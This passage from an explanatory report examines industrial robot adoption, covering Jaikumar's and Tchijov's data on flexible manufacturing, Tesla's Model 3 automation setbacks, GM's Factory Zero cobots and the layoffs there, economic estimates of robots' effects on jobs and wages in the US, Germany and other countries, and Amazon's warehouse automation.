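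Jaikumar attributed the difference to how the companies staffed these systems. In the Japanese companies, engineers made up more than 40 per cent of the workforce on the systems, compared with 8 per cent in the American ones, and the engineers who had designed a system stayed to run and improve it. American companies tended to break up the project team once the system worked, and the operators who took over avoided changing anything.

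Later data make the comparison less clear. In *FMS in Use* (1989), Tchijov used a database of 799 systems in 26 countries and considered earlier samples, including Jaikumar's, too small to be reliable. He found that systems in the five main countries made nearly the same number of products on average, between 172 and 182. The Japanese lead was narrower on other measures. Average batches were 104 parts in Japan and 128 in the United States, and the systems had cut staff by a factor of 6 in Japan and 4.7 in the United States.

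But a few extreme systems distort these averages. About 64 per cent of the Western systems, a group in which Tchijov included Japan's, made no more than 50 products. Without the seven systems that made more than 2,000 products each, the Western average fell to 98. Most American systems in the database dated from after 1982, so American firms may also have learned in the meantime. Jaikumar believed his sample covered more than half the systems in both countries.

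Making few kinds of part on a flexible system is not always a mistake. *Flexibility Ratios and Manufacturing Strategy*, a 1994 study of American plants, found that those with a clearer strategy ran fewer kinds of part on their flexible systems. Idle machines are harder to justify, because they take longer to pay for themselves. Tchijov's figures do not bear on that finding, but they show that American systems cost more, averaging $11.7 million against $7.8 million in Japan, though they were also more complex.

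### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla repeated parts of GM's experience thirty years later, in the same Fremont building that had housed NUMMI. Tesla planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, with far more automation in final assembly than other carmakers used. It made 2,425 in total in the last three months of that year.

Tesla built a complex network of conveyors to bring parts to the assembly line, but it did not work and Elon Musk had it removed. In April 2018 he wrote that "excessive automation" had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". The next month, Tesla told shareholders that it had temporarily replaced automation with manual or partly manual work in sections of the battery module line at its Nevada factory, in part of the material flow and in two steps of final assembly.

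One robot at Tesla was meant to lay a glass-fibre mat on top of the battery pack. It often failed to pick up the soft mat, and engineers spent weeks trying to improve it. Then Musk asked what the mat was for. The battery engineers thought it reduced noise, and the noise engineers thought it was for the battery. Tests showed no difference without it, so Tesla dropped both the mat and the robot. Nobody had been responsible for checking whether the step was necessary before it was automated.

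In June 2018 Tesla set up another, mostly manual assembly line in a tent beside the factory. The company made 5,031 Model 3s in the last week of the month. About a fifth of these came from the tent, so most of the recovery came from repairing and simplifying the original line, including the parts that stayed automatic. The body shop kept its robots throughout.

Technical difficulty and poor organisation are hard to separate in Tesla's case. Robots fail to handle soft mats and loose cables in well-run plants too. But Tesla ordered the machines for full-scale production before it had run the process by hand, so it discovered the difficulties when the line was already supposed to be making thousands of cars a week.

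### Factory Zero

GM's Hamtramck plant, now called Factory Zero, makes electric pickup trucks and sport utility vehicles, and GM is again adding robots to final assembly there. It has installed more than 50 Fanuc collaborative robots (Weber, 2026, *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City*). They work next to people and attach body panels to vehicles on the line, according to the Miami Herald's *GM Cut 1,000 Workers at Its EV Plant, Then Added Robots*. This is more cautious than GM's approach in 1985, since the robots take over one kind of task on a line that already runs.

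GM is also testing software that checks welds in the body shop. Inspectors used to examine four parts per shift, and the company says the software checks every weld on every body. In the 1980s the plant's computers gave staff more data than they could use, so the new software's usefulness will depend largely on how few warnings it sends and how many of them are right.

The union objected mainly to the timing. GM permanently laid off about 1,200 people at the plant in October 2025, according to an Ars Technica extract on Slashdot. A supposedly temporary layoff of 1,300 followed in March 2026, and more than 1,000 of these workers were still waiting to be recalled when the robots arrived. James Cotton, president of the UAW branch at the plant, said that GM could have brought some of them back instead. "We're disgusted that they have cobots in our plants," he told Crain's Detroit Business, as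 quoted in the Miami Herald's *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift*. Annemarije de Boer reports in Gadget Review that the branch has filed formal grievances over safety and job losses, though no other report mentions them.

The headline of Audacy's *GM replaces 1K workers with 50 robots* gets the order of events wrong. The layoffs came first, and the article attributes them to weak demand for electric models. GM says it installed the robots to improve safety and reduce physical strain. If each robot did the work of one person on each of two shifts, 50 robots would replace about 100 people, a small fraction of those laid off. The union's fear is more reasonable when applied to future jobs, because robots installed while a plant is half empty reduce the number of people it has to call back when demand recovers.

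### Unions

The evidence that unions have held back robots in general is weak. The US Commerce Department blamed unions in the 1980s, but Hamtramck and NUMMI had the same union and opposite results, and Tesla had its troubles in a plant without a union. Only about 8 per cent of American factory workers belong to a union today, so union resistance cannot explain why most plants have no robots. Sweden and Denmark, where most workers are union members, have more robots per worker than the United States.

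Since the late 1940s, the UAW has accepted new machinery in its contracts with GM in return for regular wage increases, and conflicts have mostly been about the pace of work and job security. LeVine's *U.S. Automakers Face Another Threat* describes GM's plant in Lordstown, Ohio, which opened in 1966 and soon had 26 robots and a much faster line that was brutal for the workers. They went on strike in 1972, chiefly over the pace of work and job cuts rather than the robots themselves.

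Unions that control a bottleneck can block particular machines. The contract that dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won in 2025 forbids fully automated port equipment. Managers can also provoke resistance. Roger Smith, quoted by the Tuck School of Business, warned the UAW that each extra dollar in wages made "a thousand more robots" look practical. Workers who hear that have little reason to tell engineers how to make the robots run better, as NUMMI workers did as part of their job.

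### Technicians and integrators

The evidence that a lack of skilled people slows adoption is better, though mostly indirect. It includes the prevalence of integrators in American robot hubs, Jaikumar's figures on engineers, and the growing number of mechanics and electrical engineers at AT&T's exchanges. But firms that complain of a shortage may simply be unwilling to pay more.

Small plants have fewer robots over which to spread the cost of a technician. If one technician can look after ten robot cells, a plant with ten cells spreads a salary of $80,000 at $8,000 per cell. A plant with one cell must either pay the full salary or wait for an outside specialist whenever the cell stops. The wait may last a day, during which the plant has neither the robot nor the worker it replaced. Training an existing operator is cheaper, but the plant then depends on one person who could leave for a better-paid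 job.

### Old machines and old buildings

Firms rarely scrap a machine that still works. If machine tools last 25 years and a firm replaces only those that wear out, it changes 4 per cent of them a year. Even if every new machine were automatic, 60 per cent of the old ones would still be running after ten years. This replacement rate limits how fast any technology can spread through existing plants, even if managers make no mistakes.

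The long life of existing machines cannot explain the whole delay. Numerically controlled machine tools were still rare in American workshops after 25 years on the market. If a machine tool lasts 25 years, firms would have replaced nearly all their old ones in that time, so most must have bought conventional tools again because the new kind did not suit their work or their budget.

Old buildings add to the cost of automation because columns, low ceilings and uneven floors restrict where robots and conveyors can go. Tesla needed a tent partly because its Fremont building, which dated from the 1960s, had no room for another assembly line. A modern building makes automation easier to install but does not ensure that it works. Hamtramck ran at half speed when it was new, while NUMMI, in the same Fremont building that Tesla later used, came close to the performance of Toyota's Japanese plant.

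Car plants replace much of their equipment when a new model arrives, typically every six to eight years. Changing a running line between models reduces output, so engineers who cannot show that a robot works by the time they order tools for a new model usually have to wait for the model after that.

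## What robots have done to jobs and wages

A car factory that buys welding robots may end up employing fewer people or more. The robots displace welders from some tasks, but they also make the cars cheaper, so the factory may sell more of them and need more people for the tasks that remain manual. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, call this the productivity effect. It can also add jobs outside the factory, because customers who pay less for a car can spend more on other things. Robots also create some new work, such as programming and repairing them.

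Suppose a factory has 100 workers and no costs except their wages. Robots take over a fifth of the tasks and do them 30 per cent more cheaply, the saving that Acemoglu and Restrepo assume. The factory then needs only 80 people for the same output, and its costs fall by 6 per cent. If it lowers its price by 6 per cent, employment depends on how much more customers buy. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.

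| Elasticity | Change in sales | Workers needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6% | 85 |
| 3.6 | +25% | 100 |
| 5 | +36% | 109 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo use an elasticity of 1 between the products of different industries and 5 between versions of the same product from different places. People do not buy many more cars when all cars become 6 per cent cheaper, but they readily switch to a maker that undercuts its rivals. With these elasticities, a single factory that buys robots gains nine jobs in this example, but an industry loses 15 per cent of its jobs if every factory buys them.

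### How researchers compare regions

Counting jobs before and after robots arrive does not isolate their effect. A car town may lose jobs to imports in the same years, and firms often buy robots when orders are booming. Economists therefore compare regions that differ in their exposure to robots, which they calculate from each region's industries:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the region's jobs × robots added per worker in that industry nationwide)

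Researchers estimate a region's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, because the International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry but not by town. The German car industry added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers between 1994 and 2014. From cars alone, a region with 20% of its jobs in that industry has an exposure of at least 20 robots per 1,000 workers, and a region with 1% has an exposure of about one. If employment then grows more slowly in the first region than in otherwise similar ones, robots are a likely cause.

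A national industry might also buy robots because of problems at home that would have eliminated jobs anyway. To reduce this source of error, researchers predict a country's robot use from purchases by the same industries abroad, which those problems cannot have caused. Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot purchases by European industries to predict those by American industries. They also checked that the most exposed American areas had not already been falling behind between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread quickly. The method can still give wrong results if something other than robots harmed the same industries in all rich countries at once.

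### The American estimate

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. Between 1993 and 2007 American firms added about 120,000 robots, or one per 1,000 workers. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot, with a margin of error from about 3.5 to 9.5.

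Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each robot eliminated six jobs, more than the three workers they assume it can replace. Most of the extra losses were outside manufacturing, in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Among factory workers, machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders lost the most jobs. Wages fell mainly in the lower third of the pay scale. The result also held without Detroit, the zone most exposed to robots.

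The local figure overstates the national loss because robots in Michigan also lower the price of cars in Florida and raise the profits of shareholders everywhere, and a comparison between regions misses gains that all of them share. Acemoglu and Restrepo used an economic model to account for these gains, and estimated a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 in total, and a 0.42 per cent fall in wages, which is about $170 a year for someone earning $40,000. They recommend more caution about the national figures than the local ones, because the national ones depend on the model's assumptions.

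When the researchers extended the period to 2014, the estimated effect on employment was 40 per cent smaller and the effect on wages 40 per cent larger. They suggest that wages kept falling in the affected areas, which brought back some of the jobs.

### How fast is that?

Spread over 14 years, 400,000 jobs are about 29,000 a year. Employers in the United States laid off or dismissed roughly 20 million people a year in the mid-2000s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so there were about 700 layoffs for every job lost to robots. This comparison makes robots look somewhat more harmless than they were, since most layoffs do not reduce the total number of jobs. The losses were also concentrated, with Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw the most affected, according to MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?*

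American manufacturing lost about 2.9 million jobs between 1993 and 2007. Robots account for about 5 per cent of that decline if about a third of the 400,000 jobs attributed to them were in manufacturing, as in the regional estimates. If all 400,000 had been in manufacturing, the share would be about a seventh. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that Chinese imports reduced local employment 2.5 times as much as robots did.

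The number of robots in the United States has since grown from roughly 235,000 in 2015 to about 390,000 at the end of 2024. If each additional robot still eliminated 3.3 jobs, they would have removed about 510,000 jobs in nine years, or 57,000 a year. That is about double the earlier pace, but still small relative to the country's more than 150 million jobs. American firms added about one robot per 1,000 workers, far fewer than the 5.25 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025 in a scenario that Acemoglu and Restrepo took from the Boston Consulting Group.

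### Germany and other countries

The same method gives a different result in Germany, where industry uses many more robots per worker. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014. They estimated that each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs but added about two in other sectors, mostly in firms that serve other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security companies. Total employment hardly changed. However, under the stricter of their two methods for calculating the margin of error, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is clearly different from zero.

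Their averages imply that German firms added about 110,000 robots, which would have eliminated about 190,000 manufacturing jobs over 20 years, or fewer than 10,000 a year. German manufacturing lost about 1.1 million jobs in that time, so robots would account for roughly a sixth of the decline.

German factories mostly kept the workers whose tasks robots took over. Workers in regions more exposed to robots were more likely to stay at their original plant, often in a new job with better pay and less routine work. The burden fell on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and started their careers in services instead. More of them also went to university, so they may not be worse off in the long run. Older workers who had to leave their plant usually earned less afterwards, and their earnings did not easily recover.

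Dauth and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated in regions with weaker unions. An employer that cannot easily dismiss a welder has a reason to retrain them for the next task instead of hiring someone new. This could explain part of the difference from the United States. Exports may also help explain it, since the new service jobs appeared mainly where carmakers had added robots, and German carmakers can sell their extra output abroad.

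*Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. It estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, which would have raised output per hour by about 5 per cent over the period. Prices fell, as did low-skilled workers' share of employment, but total employment did not fall significantly. Like the German study, it suggests that there can be large shifts between groups of workers even when total employment is stable.

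### Why firms with robots hire more people

Studies of individual firms usually find that those that buy robots grow. *Robots and firms* (Koch and colleagues, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2021) linked official Danish records of workers, firms and robots, and Heckman (2023) presents its estimates in a set of slides. The World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020) describes a French study by Acemoglu. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) studied Dutch firms, and *Robots and Work* covers American plants.

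| Country and period | Output of firms with robots | Employment at firms with robots | Rivals or whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1990–2016 | +20–25% in four years | +10% | substantial losses at firms without robots |
| Denmark | sales +20% | total pay +8% | no figure |
| France, 2010–2015 | no figure | hours +10.9% | industry employment −3.2% for a 20-point rise in robot use |
| Netherlands, 2009–2020 | +15% | hours +4% | rivals' hours −6% for a typical rise in competitors' robot use |
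| United States, 2010–2022 | no figure | +15% | losses at plants without robots, little change overall |

In the Spanish, French and Dutch figures, firms with robots grow partly by taking sales from firms without them. A regional study counts jobs at both kinds of firm if they are in the same region, but a study of only the firms with robots misses the jobs lost at their competitors.

Comparing firms that buy robots with firms that don't can count the same jobs twice. Suppose two similar firms have 100 workers each, and one buys robots, takes business from the other and grows to 105 workers while its rival shrinks to 95. A researcher who compares the two will report that robots raised employment by about 10 per cent, although the firms together still employ 200 people. Acemoglu and colleagues tested for this problem in the Dutch data and found that their results held.

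Firms that buy robots also differ from others before they buy them. In Spain they were already larger and more productive, and some would probably have grown anyway. Koch and colleagues write in a VoxEU summary that exporters are more likely to buy robots because they can spread the gains over more customers. Some of the rivals that lose business are therefore abroad, and a national study does not include them.

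Growth also does not help all of a firm's workers. When Danish firms adopted robots, they laid off production workers and hired engineers and technicians. Their sales rose by 20 per cent but their total pay rose by only 8 per cent, so pay fell by about a tenth relative to sales.

### Whose wages fall

The Dutch study follows individual workers as well as firms, so it can compare people whose tasks a robot could do with their colleagues. After a firm adopted robots, hourly wages were about 5 per cent lower for manual workers with routine tasks and about 3.5 per cent higher for everyone else. Much of this gap comes from the kinds of people these firms employ. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, routine manual workers lost about 1 per cent, a change hard to distinguish from zero, and the others gained 1.5 per cent. Within the same firm and year, routine manual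 workers' pay still fell by about 2.3 per cent relative to their colleagues'.

These estimates have two weaknesses. The main analysis of wages over time stops one year after a firm adopts robots. The study also counts a firm as an adopter once it has imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots. That is much less than the price of an ordinary industrial arm, although other thresholds gave similar results. Strict Dutch dismissal rules may explain why the researchers found little effect on whether existing workers kept their jobs.

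*Robots and wages* (2025), a statistical summary of 2,468 estimates from 55 papers, puts the average effect of robots on wages close to zero. It also reports that studies of the United States were more likely to be published if they found wage losses, which is a reason to treat the American estimates with some care. Even with an average effect close to zero, wages could fall for welders and rise for engineers.

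The most optimistic American estimate comes from Jon Chung and Yong Suk Lee, who studied 2005 to 2016. According to a summary by ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank in Washington, they found that robots first reduced employment and wages, but the effect later reversed until each new robot added 13 to 16 jobs. That is too many to come from the robot's own factory, so most would have to come from new business in the surrounding area. The car industry also collapsed around 2009 and then recovered, which affected the regions with the most robots, so the business cycle may explain part of the reversal.

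The robot industry makes a similar argument. IFR's *The Impact of Robots* (2026) credits robots with higher demand for labour and higher wages in key sectors. Evidence from firms that buy robots supports this better than evidence from whole industries does.

Wages also influence robot purchases. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) uses American Census data from 1992 to 2021 to compare similar firms on either side of state borders, and finds that a 10 per cent higher minimum wage raises robot adoption by about 8 per cent. If 100 plants in 1,000 would otherwise have adopted robots, the higher wage would add about eight more. Fortune (2026) notes that the researchers did not measure what happened to the workers.

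### Warehouses: more robots and more people

American warehousing companies employed a little over 600,000 people in 2010 and about 1.9 million in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and employment has fallen only slightly since. Mobile robots spread through large warehouses over the same years. Online shopping grew so fast that warehouses needed more people even where each person handled more goods. The figures do not show how many people warehouses would have hired without robots.

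Amazon had about 88,000 employees at the end of 2012, the year it bought the robot maker Kiva, and about 1.6 million at the end of 2021. Its workforce has since stopped growing, and the company's 2025 annual report puts it at more than 1.5 million, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). Its robots have increased from about 520,000 in mid-2022 to well over a million. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, thinks there may be 1.5 million, about as many as its employees.

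Robots may be one reason for the halt in hiring, but Amazon had also hired more people than it needed during the pandemic. The employee total includes office staff, and most of the robots carry shelves, so comparing the number of employees with the number of robots is a poor way to estimate how many workers a robot replaces.

### The plans in The New York Times

In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents about automation. The company's robotics team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives had told the board they hoped to keep the American workforce from growing until 2033, although they expected to sell twice as many products by then. The newspaper calculated that Amazon would avoid hiring more than 600,000 people. The team ultimately aimed to automate 75 per cent of operations.

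To sell twice as much with the same workforce over about nine years, Amazon would have to raise output per worker by roughly 8 per cent a year. Its model for this is a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, which, according to the newspaper, needed a quarter fewer workers than it would have without the new robots. But copying that design elsewhere takes time, and people still pick most goods by hand. Amazon also dropped its Blue Jay system within months of announcing it.

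Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view, not its overall hiring strategy. It pointed out that it planned to hire 250,000 people for the coming holiday season. A year later it announced an even larger plan, as Hale (2026) reports in *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*. Neither plan contradicts the documents, because a company can hire a record number of temporary workers for the Christmas peak and still need fewer permanent staff than it would without robots.

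### Layoffs, avoided hiring and changed work

Amazon has cut jobs repeatedly, but its recent cuts were in offices. James (2026), in *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again*, reports that in December 2026 the company was eliminating hundreds of jobs in its retail and human resources departments. These cuts are not evidence that robots are replacing people who pick and pack orders.

A warehouse can shrink without layoffs because so many people leave. In 2021 The New York Times put the turnover of Amazon's hourly workers at about 150 per cent a year. At that rate, a warehouse with 4,000 workers has to hire 6,000 people a year to stay the same size. The documents from 2025 described a warehouse of about this size near Atlanta that might need 1,200 fewer people after new robots arrived. It could make that cut in about ten weeks by not replacing people who left. Nobody would be laid off, but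 1,200 people who would have found work there would have to look elsewhere, much like the young Germans who found fewer openings in factories.

Robots also change the work of people who keep their jobs. At Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, hundreds of robots move goods and sort parcels, and people spend more of their time on monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting, according to *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026). Stenlund writes that the robots have not yet made the staff redundant. A senior manager there called the long-term effect on jobs uncertain (IBTimes UK, *'Who Knows?'*, 2026). Some workers have moved into technical jobs, but not everyone can, because a warehouse needs far fewer technicians than pickers.

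A 2025 study in ILR Review, as described by IT之家, found 40 per cent fewer serious injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its conventional ones, but 77 per cent more minor injuries related to repetitive movements. In online posts that the researchers analysed, workers said the robotic warehouses were less physically tiring but more mentally tiring because the pace was faster. Earlier reports by a union federation, using Amazon's data for 2017 to 2020, found higher overall injury rates in the robotic warehouses.

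### What the data cannot show yet

The regional studies rely on the IFR's counts of industrial robots, which leave out mobile robots. There is therefore no comparable estimate for warehouses, where driverless vehicles have spread fastest. Amazon could compare staffing in its buildings with and without the newest equipment, but it does not publish those figures. Outsiders can count layoffs because large employers have to announce them, but there is no similar record of workers a company decided not to hire.

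The studies also end too early to cover robots that learn from data. Acemoglu and Restrepo's American estimates stop in 2014, Chung and Lee's in 2016, the Dutch data in 2020 and the study of American plants in 2022. Robots that learn from data are still rare. If all of the roughly 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 had worked in factories, they would have removed about 43,000 jobs at the American rate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot, too few to detect in national statistics.

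That rate may not apply to the new machines. It comes mostly from robots that weld, paint and move parts along fixed paths, each of which took over a narrow set of tasks from people with similar skills. A robot that can pack many kinds of goods would compete with a different and larger group of workers, including those in small plants that never bought a conventional robot. It might replace fewer people per machine if it is slow, or more if it runs day and night. Acemoglu and Restrepo warned that employment and wages might respond differently once robots become widespread.
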